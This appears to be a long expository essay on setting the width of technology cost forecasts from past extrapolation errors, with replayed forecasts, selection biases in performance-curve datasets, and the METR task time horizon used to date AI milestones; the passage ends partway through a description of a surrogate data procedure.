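# Setting the Width of Technology Forecasts, and of AI Milestone Dates, from the Errors of Past Trend Extrapolations

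## What a trend forecast is and why its error has to be measured

Trend extrapolation is a standard method of technological forecasting. A forecaster fits a simple curve to past figures for a technology's cost or performance and extends it past the last data point. The method has some basis, since many technologies, from transistors to industrial chemicals, have improved by a roughly constant percentage each year for long stretches. Energy planners and investors use it to estimate what a technology will cost in ten or twenty years, and AI researchers have more recently used it to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. The result is a single number or date, which is hard to plan around without an estimate of how far off it could be. There are several ways to make that estimate, and they can give very different answers.

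### Performance curves

The raw material is a performance curve, meaning a time series of one technology's unit cost or performance, usually with one figure per year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare the curves for solar modules and coal. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, which is about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. In 2013 it cost $0.82. That is a fall by a factor of about 2,330, and since 1980 the decline has averaged about 10% a year. The price of coal, after inflation, has wandered within a factor of three or so over 150 years and shows no long-run trend at all. (These are prices for modules and fuel, not for finished electricity, so they don't settle which power source is cheaper.)

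Most people who look at the two curves would bet on solar getting cheaper and coal staying at roughly the same price. Farmer and Lafond imagine a sceptic who asks how anybody knows that coal won't drop dramatically over the next 20 years while solar climbs back up. They concede that trends do break, and that several in their own data did, but they reply that one can count how often this happens and measure how far off it makes the forecasts.

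Unit cost is a crude measure of technological progress. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that a computer has speed, storage capacity, size and price, and that no single number captures them all. The paper still uses inflation-adjusted unit cost because it allows beer and transistors to be included in the same database, even though a transistor in a modern chip is rather different from an early one.

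### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised Moore's law extends the idea to any technology and assumes that cost or performance changes by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(0) is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost. A negative drift means the technology is getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 for transistors, or about 39% cheaper every year, compared with −0.10 for solar modules and −0.02 for American milk. On a graph with a logarithmic cost axis, each of these costs follows a roughly straight line.

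Wright's law, after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, replaces the calendar with experience. It assumes that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

p = a × Q^ω

Q is the total number of units produced so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and ω is a negative number. If ω is −0.32, for example, every doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%. Time does not appear in the formula, so the predicted cost falls only when more units are made.

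Wright's law and Moore's law often give nearly the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that when cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with a drift of ωr. Nagy and colleagues found roughly steady growth in cumulative production for almost all of their 62 technologies.

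### Errors on a logarithmic scale

Suppose a forecaster in 2013 extends the solar price of $0.82 for ten years at a drift of −0.10. The forecast for 2023 is $0.82 × e^(−1), or about $0.30. If the price turns out to be $0.60, the forecast is off by a factor of two. It is also off by a factor of two if the price turns out to be $0.15, although the first miss is about 30 cents and the second about 15 cents.

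The log error is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual value to the forecast value. It gives misses by the same factor the same size in either direction, so it is +0.69 when the actual value is twice the forecast and −0.69 when it is half.

| Size of log error | Miss by a factor of | Actual price if above a $0.30 forecast | Actual price if below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | $0.33 | $0.27 |
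| 0.69 | 2 | $0.60 | $0.15 |
| 2.3 | 10 | $3.00 | $0.03 |

Small log errors are approximately equal to percentage errors (0.1 is a miss of about 10%), but large ones are not. Log errors also have no units, so errors for solar modules and memory chips can be pooled.

Working in logarithms is also practical because a forecaster can convert both ends of a range back to dollars without changing its stated probability, as Chatfield (1998) notes in *Prediction Intervals*. The converted central forecast, however, is the median cost, not the average, which is why Farmer and Lafond describe their forecasts as forecasts of the median.

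### Slope, scatter and forecast error

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future value with a stated probability. Chatfield distinguishes it from a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true slope of a trend. The test of prediction intervals is their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals with a given stated probability. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain 80% of outcomes, they are too narrow, even if the forecaster computed them carefully.

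A band around a trend line may represent any of three quantities. Uncertainty about the slope comes from having limited data, since a slightly different set of points would have given a slightly steeper or flatter line. Scatter is the distance of the past points from the fitted line, and statisticians call these distances residuals, or in-sample errors. Forecast error, or out-of-sample error, is the gap between a prediction and a value that was not used to fit the line. Only forecast error measures how far off a forecast is, which is what its users want to know.

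Farmer and Lafond write down how the slope enters into it. For a forecast horizon τ, meaning a forecast that looks τ years ahead, the log error is

error = τ × (μ − μ̂) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ)

where μ̂ is the drift that the forecaster estimated, μ is the true drift, and each n is the random shock in one future year. A small mistake about the slope gets multiplied by the number of years. The shocks pile up on top of it, and they would do so even if somebody handed the forecaster the exact true slope. So a very tight interval for the slope is compatible with a very large forecast error.

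Forecast errors accumulate only if shocks have lasting effects. The usual way of fitting Moore's law, a straight line through the logged data, assumes that one year's deviation has no effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond instead let each shock shift the starting point for all later years, and they report that this version forecasts more accurately on average, especially at short range. If they are right, the uncertainty band around a forecast should widen with every year ahead instead of keeping a constant width around the fitted line.

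All of this still assumes that the drift stays constant. If the trend itself bends, neither term of the equation covers it.

### Why intervals from residuals come out too narrow

The fitted line is chosen to make the residuals small, and future points play no part in the fit. That alone would make the residuals understate forecast error, and Chatfield lists further reasons. The errors may not follow the normal distribution that most formulas assume. The analyst may have chosen the wrong model, or the process may change after the forecast, as many economic series did with the oil crisis of 1973. Analysts also tend to try many models, keep the one that fits best, and then compute the interval as though they had known from the start that it was true.

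Chatfield describes two cases that show why a forecast's error has to be measured. In the first, he and a colleague fitted neural networks to a well-known set of airline data. The typical one-step-ahead error on new points was about twice the error on the points used for fitting, and more complicated networks fitted the data better but forecast worse. In the second, the statistician David Draper took ten economic models for predicting the price of oil from data up to 1980. Their intervals for the 1990 price often differed wildly, and none contained the actual price. Draper estimated that any one model accounted for only about 20% of the real uncertainty, and that the rest came from the choice of model.

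The pattern in these two cases also holds across large collections of series. *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors* (Makridakis and Winkler, 1989) found large and somewhat variable differences between fitting errors and later forecasting errors. *Confidence intervals* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987) examined the 1,001 series of the M-competition, a 1982 contest between extrapolation methods. During fitting, about the expected share of points fell outside the intervals. For the great majority of series and methods, the share was much higher during forecasting.

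Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, measured the shortfall on 111 of those series. He built 95% intervals from the spread of the fitting errors, assuming they were normally distributed, and counted how many later observations fell inside. He then repeated the test with much wider intervals based on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. These extended about 4.5 standard errors on each side, compared with about 2 under the normal distribution.

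| Series | Inside "95%" normal intervals | Inside "95%" Chebyshev intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All 111 | 79.1% | 95.8% |
| 20 annual series | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| 17 series with fewer than 20 fitted points | 57.3% | 82.7% |

The lower rows are the most worrying here, because performance curves are usually annual, and Farmer and Lafond describe theirs as often only 15 or 20 points long. Gardner's series are not performance curves, and 17 short series give only a rough estimate. The two rows also overlap, since most of the annual series are short. Still, the intervals for the short series were too narrow even after their width was more than doubled.

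### Measuring past misses instead

The alternative is to estimate the error from how wrong the method's past forecasts were, instead of deriving it from the fit. Chatfield credits an early version to Williams and Goodman, who in 1971 worked with monthly counts of business telephone lines. They fitted their model to the first part of the record, forecast the rest, and recorded the errors, then moved the dividing line forward one month and repeated the process. They set the width of the interval from the collected errors, without assuming anything about their distribution. This took a lot of computing for the time. Seventeen years later, Gardner called the procedure tedious and knew of no further applications.

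Lee and Scholtes (2013) explain in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* why measuring a forecast's error is worth the trouble. An out-of-sample error combines every cause of error, whether random variation, a badly estimated parameter or a wrong model, so a forecaster can correct the interval without finding out what is wrong with the forecasting rule. If the rule runs too high on average, its past errors (actual minus forecast) will average below zero, and the forecaster can shift the interval down by that amount. Any extra spread the rule adds to the errors will also widen the interval. Lee and Scholtes prove that intervals built this way reach the right coverage on average, given enough data, even when the forecasting model is wrong.

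The proof requires that the statistical behaviour of the series stay the same over time, after suitable adjustment for things like trend. It also needs a lot of data. In the paper's simulations and tests, forecasts up to ten steps ahead were fairly reliable with more than 120 observations. A performance curve with 20 yearly points has far fewer.

The forecaster therefore has to estimate the likely error from a set of past cases, called a reference class. Nagy and colleagues assume that all technologies follow the same kind of process, each with its own parameters, and Farmer and Lafond make the same assumption when they replay old forecasts for 53 technologies. On that basis they estimate, for instance, that solar modules had roughly a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. This estimate depends on the assumption that solar modules belong in the same class as the other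 technologies.

### The same gap in AI milestone dates

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation METR, introduced the task time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. The researchers timed people on most of a set of 170 software and research tasks, ran each AI system on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success rate against task length to find where it crosses 50%. The task time horizon was 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for its o3 model of 2025.

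The logarithm of this measure follows a fairly straight line when plotted against release dates from 2019 to early 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They extended the line to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, which is about six and a half doublings beyond o3. This gave a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

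They got that width by resampling the tasks, runs and models, and by varying choices in the analysis. This shows how much the fitted line could have shifted with somewhat different data, which is uncertainty about the line and not forecast error. They say the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, which they think account for most of their uncertainty, and they expect real forecasts to have larger errors. There was already a sign of this in their data, where models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, well outside the interval for the whole period, though from few models.

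The solar forecaster of 2013 faced the same gap. An AI forecaster has even less evidence, since six years of data and a dozen frontier models allow few replayed forecasts of events several years ahead. The obvious alternative is to use forecast errors from technologies with longer records. How wide should the range around an extended exponential trend be, given how far such extensions have missed before? And do the errors for solar modules, memory chips and industrial chemicals give the right width for the date of an AI milestone?

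## Choosing the past technologies to learn from

The main studies of errors in extrapolating technology trends draw on the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which holds cost and production histories for many technologies. Béla Nagy and his collaborators built it by searching research articles, government reports and market research. They took every series they could get that met their conditions, and made no attempt to sample industries evenly. Each series had to use the same unit throughout and give both a price or cost and a production figure for at least 10 years without a gap. That left 62 technologies for their 2013 study, with records of 10 to 39 years.

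Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from the same place. They added figures for solar modules, nuclear power and DNA sequencing from other sources and removed technologies that were too similar to each other, which left 66 series. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) is a public copy of all 66. Its data run from 1929 to 2013, so it lacks more recent solar prices, and it doesn't include lithium-ion batteries.

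It is unclear whether anyone still updates the Santa Fe original. INET Oxford, where Farmer and Lafond work, plans a new data resource on technological change that may succeed it. The resource will cover energy and AI, and Our World in Data will host it. Researchers at INET Oxford have also compiled adoption histories for 120 mature technologies. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses these histories to study how technologies spread, but they record adoption rather than cost.

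### From 66 series to 53

Farmer and Lafond wanted only technologies whose costs were falling. For each series, they ran a one-sided t-test on the yearly changes in log cost to see whether the average change was clearly below zero, given how much the changes varied. They dropped the 13 series that failed at the 10% level.

| Sector | Collected | Kept | Dropped | Share of replayed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
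| Chemicals (including metals) | 43 | 39 | Carbon disulfide, hydrofluoric acid, sodium hydrosulfite, magnesium | 42% |
| Energy | 10 | 4 | Nuclear power, crude oil, gasoline, onshore gas pipelines, gas-fired power, Brazilian ethanol | 14% |
| Hardware | 4 | 4 | None | 16% |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 3 | Free-standing gas ranges | 6% |
| Food | 4 | 2 | Corn, refined cane sugar | 21% |
| Genomics | 1 | 1 | None | Under 1% |
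| All | 66 | 53 | 13 series | 100% |

The shares in the last column follow from the lengths of the series. Farmer and Lafond's main test bases each forecast on five past yearly changes and looks up to 20 years ahead. A 13-year series allows 28 such forecasts and a 40-year series allows 490, so longer series have far more weight.

Nearly three quarters of the technologies are chemicals. Their series cover one industry over roughly the same years, with overlapping raw materials, so they count as fewer than 39 independent cases. Many of the records come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop around then, just before the oil crisis of 1973. Many of these products are made from oil or gas, so records that ran to 1980 might well contain some much larger forecast errors.

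Most of the chemical records are too short to test long forecasts. Only nine of the 53 technologies have enough data for a forecast 20 years ahead. American milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about 45% of those forecasts and about 20% of the forecasts at all ranges. Lafond and colleagues mention in a footnote that the milk series measures performance, not cost. They left some very long series out of their study to keep them from dominating the errors, but they kept milk, with 78 years.

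Milk has a volatility of only 0.02, compared with 0.38 for DRAM memory chips. Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the technology's own volatility before pooling, so milk's low volatility does not by itself narrow the pooled errors. But any conclusion about how errors grow over 20 years depends heavily on this one agricultural product. They also tried giving each technology equal weight, and report that the results do not change qualitatively.

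### Units, prices and duplicates

A cost curve only makes sense if the product stays the same. Electricity is a good case because a kilowatt-hour in 1960 does the same work as one today. Even so, Farmer and Lafond point out that rules for cleaner and safer generation have raised the cost of coal and nuclear power, which looks like a failure to improve when measured by price per kilowatt-hour. For television sets, price alone misses much of the improvement, since later sets are much better products. Economists can adjust prices for quality, but this requires data on each model's features. Farmer and Lafond judged the work prohibitive for their whole collection, and say that dropping every questionable series would have left them with very little data.

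How much this affects forecast errors depends on how the quality changed. If television sets improved at a steady pace, the unadjusted price understates the drift by about the same amount every year, and a forecast of the unadjusted price is no worse. If quality improved in jumps, the jumps appear as shocks and make the errors larger.

Prices bring a similar problem, because a firm may sell below cost to win a market and raise its margin later, so that the price falls more slowly than the cost. Farmer and Lafond describe most of their figures as costs and a few as prices. Lafond and colleagues, who use nearly the same data, say that unit costs are often unavailable, in which case the figures are prices. Someone forecasting what buyers will pay may prefer prices, but the collection mixes them with costs.

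Farmer and Lafond tried to remove duplicates by keeping one dataset per technology, chosen by data quality and length, but their 53 datasets still include two for low-density polyethylene and two for aluminium. The two aluminium series have the same drift of −0.02, but the volatility is 0.04 in the 17-year record and 0.08 in the 40-year one. Interval width is proportional to volatility, so a forecaster using the same amount of past data from each would get an interval twice as wide from the 40-year record.

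Adding or dropping a single year can matter almost as much. Lafond and colleagues had to remove years without production figures, and their laser diode series has 12 years, while Farmer and Lafond's has 13. The estimated volatility is 0.20 for the shorter series and 0.29 for the longer. This is a reason to avoid very short records, but a strict minimum length would have made the collection much smaller. Farmer and Lafond kept four series with fewer than 10 years of data. The shortest, for the sweetener sorbitol, has eight years, enough for three replayed forecasts.

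Nagy and colleagues accept that their data contain significant measurement errors that they cannot quantify, but they hope that across many independent series the errors will be random and not all in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond add that cleaner data would very likely improve the forecasts. Both claims are plausible for noisy units and mixed prices, and if they hold, intervals based on this collection are somewhat wider than they need to be. However, the errors from choosing which technologies to include probably are in the same direction.

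### What the significance filter removes

The t-test used every year in each series, including years that were still in the future when most of the replayed forecasts were made. Suppose the log cost of some product falls by 0.10 a year for ten years and then rises by 0.10 a year for the next ten. The average change over the whole record is zero, so the product fails the test. A forecaster at year ten would have seen a steady decline and extended it. By year twenty, the forecast would be too low by 2.0 in log cost, a factor of about seven. A reference class needs to include errors like this, but the test excludes them.

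The test ignores the order of the changes, so it also drops a product whose cost rose for ten years and then fell for ten. But a forecaster looking for improving technologies at year ten would never have picked that product. Compared with a choice someone could have made at the time, the test therefore mainly removes cases in which the cost ended up above the forecast. The resulting intervals should be too narrow, especially on the high-cost side.

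How much too narrow the forecast ranges are depends on whether trends break. The basic random walk with drift assumes that the drift never changes and that the shocks are independent and normally distributed. A forecast error in this model comes from the difference between later and earlier yearly changes, while the t-test uses the average of all the changes relative to their spread. By a standard result in statistics, the rescaled errors are then independent of the test, so dropping the series that fail it doesn't change the distribution of those errors. The filter therefore does no harm if the model is right, but if trends sometimes reverse, it removes some of the evidence against the model.

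So leaving out the flat series probably loses little. Crude oil has a drift of 0.01 and gasoline a drift of about zero, and a technology that has always wandered without a trend can still be quite forecastable. The important question is whether any of the 13 changed direction.

Nuclear power is the most conspicuous name on the list. Its drift in Farmer and Lafond's table is +0.13, so its cost rose by about 14% a year on average. Simple extrapolation might not have done badly, because five years of rising costs would have produced a forecast of further rises. Expert forecasts of US nuclear costs, however, were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The absence of nuclear power therefore matters most to a forecaster who chooses the reference class by how costs were expected to change, since a list made in 1960 of technologies about to get cheaper would surely have included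 it.

Its removal also narrows the energy technologies to solar modules, concentrating solar power, geothermal electricity and Danish wind turbines. All four are renewables that got cheaper, so they include no relevant case for a planner who wants to know how far off a cost forecast for a new reactor design could be.

The filter is also stricter for short records than for long ones. With eight years of data, a series passes only if its average yearly fall is more than about half its volatility. With 79 years, about 15% of its volatility is enough. Magnesium counts as improving or not depending on which record is used. The series labelled primary magnesium, with 40 years of data, passes easily, while another magnesium series, with 19 years, shows almost no trend and fails.

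Farmer and Lafond tested whether their results depend on which technologies they used. They drew 26 of the 53 at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and measured how the errors grew with the forecast horizon. The shape of the growth did not change. This is evidence that no handful of series is responsible for the result, and it partly answers the worry about milk, which was missing from about half of the draws. But every draw came from the 53 technologies that had already passed the filter, so the test could not detect a bias that all of them share. No draw could include nuclear power or any other dropped series, and an average draw contained 19 chemicals.

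A better check would be to reapply the t-test at each forecast date, using only the data up to then, and keep the series that pass. This is not difficult, since all 66 series are public, but Farmer and Lafond do not report doing it. They answer the sceptic by counting how often trends broke in the 53 series, and that count is probably too low.

Even all 66 series would leave out some failures. Lafond and colleagues say that the database comes from experience curves in the published literature and is not a representative sample of products, which limits how far their results generalise. Researchers tend to draw experience curves for products that people went on making. The rule of 10 unbroken years with production data also excludes failures, because a product abandoned after six years cannot qualify. Nagy and colleagues found that annual production rarely fell by much for any technology in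 the database, which made one of the laws they were comparing hard to test. This also suggests that the database has few technologies in decline.

### Collections that measure performance

Christopher Magee's group at MIT has assembled its own records over two decades, mostly of technologies' performance rather than their unit cost. Koh and Magee organise their data by function, meaning storing, transporting or transforming something. They did this first for information technology and then for energy, where their database covers more than 100 years for each function. A function such as storing energy outlasts any particular device, so the record can continue when one product replaces another. These long records would help in setting an interval, because a few dozen century-long series would give many more errors at 20 years and beyond. Farmer and Lafond have only nine technologies at that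 range, and many of their errors come from milk.

According to Lafond and colleagues, a 2016 study by Magee and co-authors found that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by yearly patent output, did not grow exponentially. Fields like these are worth adding because Nagy and colleagues could only use technologies with a production record. Including them would show whether forecast errors are larger for technologies that are not in steadily growing mass production.

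Magee, Triulzi and Alstott also publicly released performance records and matching sets of patents for 30 technology domains, alongside a 2020 paper on estimating improvement rates from patents. Thirty is fewer than 53, but these domains are not mostly chemicals. Replaying forecasts on them in the same way could show whether forecasts of performance miss by as much, relative to the volatility of the series, as forecasts of cost do. That comparison would be useful for AI because the task time horizon is a measure of performance, though it would not settle whether AI belongs in the same class as any of these technologies.

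The largest collection, from a 2021 study by Singh, Triulzi and Magee, contains predicted rates of improvement for 1,757 technology domains, not histories of measured performance. TechNext, a company that builds on this research, puts the out-of-sample correlation of its predictions at about 0.72, which means that they account for about half of the variation in the rates. For a technology with no track record, a forecaster can use such a prediction as a reasonable first guess at the slope. The collection has no past forecasts to replay, so the width of the interval still has to come from the smaller collections.

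## Replaying old forecasts to measure how far they missed

A hindcast is a forecast made from a year partway through an old performance curve, using only the data up to that year. Repeating this from every possible year, for every technology in a collection, produces thousands of forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond chose this test partly because it mimics what a real forecaster does and makes good use of short records.

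### The procedure

Farmer and Lafond go through these steps for each technology:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each year's cost.
2. Choose the estimation window m, the number of past yearly changes behind each forecast. Five changes need six years of data, so with m = 5 the earliest possible starting year is the sixth.
3. Estimate the drift as the average of the m most recent yearly changes, and the volatility as their standard deviation.
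4. Forecast every later year in the record by starting from the current log cost and adding the drift once for each year ahead.
5. Subtract each forecast from the actual log cost. Record this log error together with its forecast horizon and the volatility from step 3.
6. Move the starting year forward by one, so that the window gains the newest change and loses the oldest. Repeat from step 3 until there are no later years left to forecast.

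Here is an invented product with eight years of data.

| Year | Cost | Log cost | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.48 | 4.60 | |
| 2 | $90.02 | 4.50 | −0.10 |
| 3 | $85.63 | 4.45 | −0.05 |
| 4 | $73.70 | 4.30 | −0.15 |
| 5 | $65.37 | 4.18 | −0.12 |
| 6 | $60.34 | 4.10 | −0.08 |
| 7 | $63.43 | 4.15 | +0.05 |
| 8 | $60.34 | 4.10 | −0.05 |

In year 6 the forecaster has five changes, which add up to −0.50, so the drift is −0.10. The forecast is 4.00 for year 7 and 3.90 for year 8. In year 7 the window covers the changes into years 3 to 7, which add up to −0.35, so the drift is −0.07 and the forecast for year 8 is 4.08. The record then ends, so the product gives three forecasts.

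| Forecast made in | Forecast for | Forecast log cost | Actual log cost | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | Year 7 | 4.00 ($54.60) | 4.15 ($63.43) | +0.15 |
| Year 6 | Year 8 | 3.90 ($49.40) | 4.10 ($60.34) | +0.20 |
| Year 7 | Year 8 | 4.08 ($59.15) | 4.10 ($60.34) | +0.02 |

The volatility in the year 6 window is about 0.04, so the forecaster's first error is nearly four times as large as a typical yearly deviation up to then. One year later the estimated volatility doubles to 0.08, because the window now includes the cost increase. Step 5 keeps the volatility estimated on the forecast date because using the volatility of the whole record would give the forecaster in year 6 information about year 7.

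The drift estimate also depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because the changes in between add up to the difference between their logs. An unusual or badly measured final year therefore distorts both the forecast's starting point and its drift. If the latest recorded cost is 10% too high, the starting point rises by about 0.1 in log cost and the drift by 0.02 a year. After 20 years the forecast is about 0.5 too high in log cost, a factor of 1.65. This probably accounts for some of the error in long hindcasts with short windows.

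### Alberth's test, counted in doublings

Earlier studies set up this procedure differently. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) tested Wright's law on 12 technologies, including solar modules, DRAM chips, Brazilian ethanol and the Ford Model T. Alberth fitted a line to the first two data points, with log price against log cumulative production, and forecast the price after one to six further doublings of production. Alberth then compared the forecasts with the recorded prices, added the next data point and fitted the line again. The 12 technologies gave up to 130 forecasts one doubling ahead, but only four had enough data for a forecast six doublings ahead.

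The log errors were fairly symmetrical and averaged close to zero. At six doublings the average error was about 0.07 on a base-2 scale, or about 5%, while a technology that gets 20% cheaper with each doubling would fall in price by a factor of nearly four over that range. Alberth took this as strong support for experience curves. The near-zero average means the forecasts were not systematically too high or too low, but it doesn't measure the size of individual misses. Forecasts that were always off by a factor of three, half the time in each direction, would also have an average log error of zero.

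The width of an interval depends on the spread of the errors, and for combined-cycle gas power that spread was about as large as the cost change Alberth was trying to forecast. Six forecasts looked two doublings ahead, or eight to nine years, and ranged from 18% too low to 10% too high. The actual cost fell by only about 22% over the 16-year record, from 4.3 to 3.37 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Alberth also tested whether forecasts improve as data accumulate. The average error moved closer to zero, but the spread of the errors grew by about 50%, which is surprising because the method's first forecasts extend a line through only two points. Alberth considers the result inconclusive and suggests that it may come from measuring the forecast horizon in doublings of cumulative production. A factory that makes a million units a year needs one year to go from one million to two million in total, and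 eight years to go from eight million to 16 million. Both are one doubling, but much more can go wrong in eight years. In Alberth's data, one doubling typically took two to six years and three doublings took six to 12. The errors therefore can't be turned directly into an interval for a particular calendar year.

Giving recent data more weight didn't clearly help either. Alberth raised the weights by 10% or 20% a year, which reduced the bias of the longer forecasts but increased their spread. The weighted version followed solar module prices better when their decline slowed, but nobody could have told from the data available then whether the slowdown was permanent.

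In the journal version of the study, *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve*, Alberth (2008) calls the curve a "useful forecasting model", which is a little more cautious than the working paper's "highly effective estimator". Lafond and colleagues report that Alberth found experience curves vastly superior to a simple time trend. This result needed checking on a larger collection, because it came from 12 technologies, all of which Alberth admits were successful to some degree.

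### Nagy and colleagues' test, and what grows by 2.5% a year

Nagy and colleagues replayed forecasts for their 62 technologies, measuring each forecast's horizon in years. For each starting year, they fitted six laws to all the earlier data and used each law to forecast every later year. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, Goddard's law, a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and a combination of Wright's and Moore's laws. In Goddard's law, cost depends on annual production, so progress comes from economies of scale.

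The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws, which the economist William Nordhaus had studied, fitted the past well but produced large and inconsistent forecast errors, so it was dropped. The other five laws yielded 7,549 errors each, or 37,745 in total, and performed similarly. Goddard's law did worse at short range, and the combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws did worse at long range. Wright's law did best overall, with Moore's law slightly behind and falling further behind at longer range. The gap between those two was much smaller than Alberth had found.

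Their best-known result is that errors grow at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. It is easy to read this as meaning that a forecast gets 2.5% less accurate with each extra year, so that a 20-year forecast would be off by about 50%. But the quantity that grows is the square root of the absolute log error, and it grows by adding about 0.025 each year:

√|log error| ≈ a + b × τ

Here τ is the forecast horizon in years. The intercept a was between 0.16 and 0.19 for the five laws, and the slope b was between 0.024 and 0.028. The logarithms appear to be to base 10, since the caption of one chart equates an error of 0.5 with a factor of three. To get the size of the miss, one has to square the root error and then raise 10 to that power. With a = 0.175 and b = 0.025, this gives:

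| Years ahead | Root error | Log error (base 10) | Typical miss by a factor of | Same miss as a natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.04 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.425 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.550 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.675 | 0.46 | 2.9 | 1.05 |

So the typical 20-year miss is nearly a factor of three. The table's figures are typical misses, not the ends of a 95% interval. If the log errors are roughly normal, squaring the average root error gives almost exactly the median miss, and about half of all outcomes should be further off than the table suggests. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. They point out that the range shows the expected error, not confidence limits. Planning as though costs outside that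 range were unlikely would have been far too confident.

The average also hides large differences between technologies. Nagy and colleagues let each one have its own intercept and slope, and the slopes ran from roughly 0.007 to 0.040 a year. With the average intercept, those two slopes give typical 20-year misses by factors of about 1.3 and 9. The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the differences between forecasting laws such as Moore's and Wright's. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast, and an interval based on the average would be much too wide for them.

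The square-root formula also only describes the data, without a theory of why errors should grow this way. Nagy and colleagues tried a family of transformations and kept the one that made the errors easiest to model as a straight line. Farmer and Lafond describe the assumptions needed to pool errors from different forecast horizons as ad hoc. I would not use the formula for forecasts much beyond the 20 or 30 years that the data can test.

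### Farmer and Lafond's design

Nagy and colleagues extended the fitted line, which may already be some way from the latest actual cost. Farmer and Lafond instead started each forecast from that cost. They also gave every forecast the same amount of past data. With an expanding window, a forecast late in a long series can use more than 30 years of data and an early one only a few years, so an average over both is hard to interpret.

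Their main test uses a window of m = 5, which they call "admittedly very small". They chose it to get as many forecasts as possible, because they cared more about testing a method of estimating errors than about making the best forecasts. A 20-year series allows 105 forecasts with m = 5 but only six with m = 16, and fewer than a third of the technologies have enough data for a window longer than 16.

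The hindcasts therefore use much less data than a real forecaster would have. Farmer and Lafond's own forecast for solar modules uses all 33 available yearly changes, so its interval should be narrower than the raw errors from five-change windows suggest. To set that interval, they need a formula that accounts for the length of the window.

With m = 5, the 53 technologies allow 8,212 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond use the 6,391 that extend at most 20 years ahead. They describe this limit as somewhat arbitrary and report that raising it to 73 years, the longest range that any series allows, made no significant difference. But US milk accounts for 1,431 of the 1,821 forecasts beyond 20 years, so that check provides little evidence about other technologies. Lafond and colleagues later applied the same procedure to Wright's law.

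### Why long series dominate

The heavy weight of long series comes from a simple count. In a series of T years, the first possible forecast date is year m + 1, which leaves T − (m + 1) later years to forecast. The next date leaves one fewer, and so on down to one. The sum is

number of forecasts = [T − (m + 1)] × [T − m] / 2

This is 2 × 3 / 2 = 3 for the invented product. For the 79-year milk series it is 73 × 74 / 2 = 2,701, almost a third of the 8,212.

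Farmer and Lafond's check with equal weights eases the concern about milk, but it gives sorbitol's three forecasts as much weight as milk's 1,270 within the 20-year limit. No weighting scheme can make up for the shortage of long records.

### Overlapping forecasts

A more serious problem is that the errors are not independent, even within a single technology. In the invented series, the cost rise in year 7 caused all of the +0.15 error and three quarters of the +0.20 error. It then entered the window for the third forecast and changed that forecast's drift. So the three errors came from two years of new data, and one of those years caused most of the total error.

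This happens on a much larger scale in a real series. Two ten-year forecasts made one year apart have nine future years in common, and their estimation windows share four of their five changes. A single jump in price can appear in hundreds of errors. The milk series contains 54 separate 20-year forecasts, but each uses 25 yearly changes (five for the window and 20 for the outcome). The series has only 78 changes, so at most three of the forecasts can be chosen without any two sharing a change.

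Overlap between forecasts makes the average error much less certain than the number of forecasts suggests, though it doesn't bias the average. An analyst who treated 6,391 errors as independent observations would get too small a margin of error, and might reject a good model because of one unlucky decade. Keeping only forecasts that don't overlap would avoid this, but would discard almost all of the data.

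Farmer and Lafond's remedy is to simulate the entire exercise, overlap included. They call it a surrogate data procedure, and it works like this:

1. For each technology, take the drift and volatility estimated from its full record, and choose one value of the autocorrelation parameter θ for all technologies.
2. Generate an artificial cost series of the same length, by adding the drift and a random shock each year.
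3. Run the same hindcasts on the artificial series as on the real ones, with the same window and the same number of forecasts.
4. Calculate the same summary, such as the average squared error at each forecast horizon after dividing by volatility.
5. Repeat with new random shocks, thousands of times.

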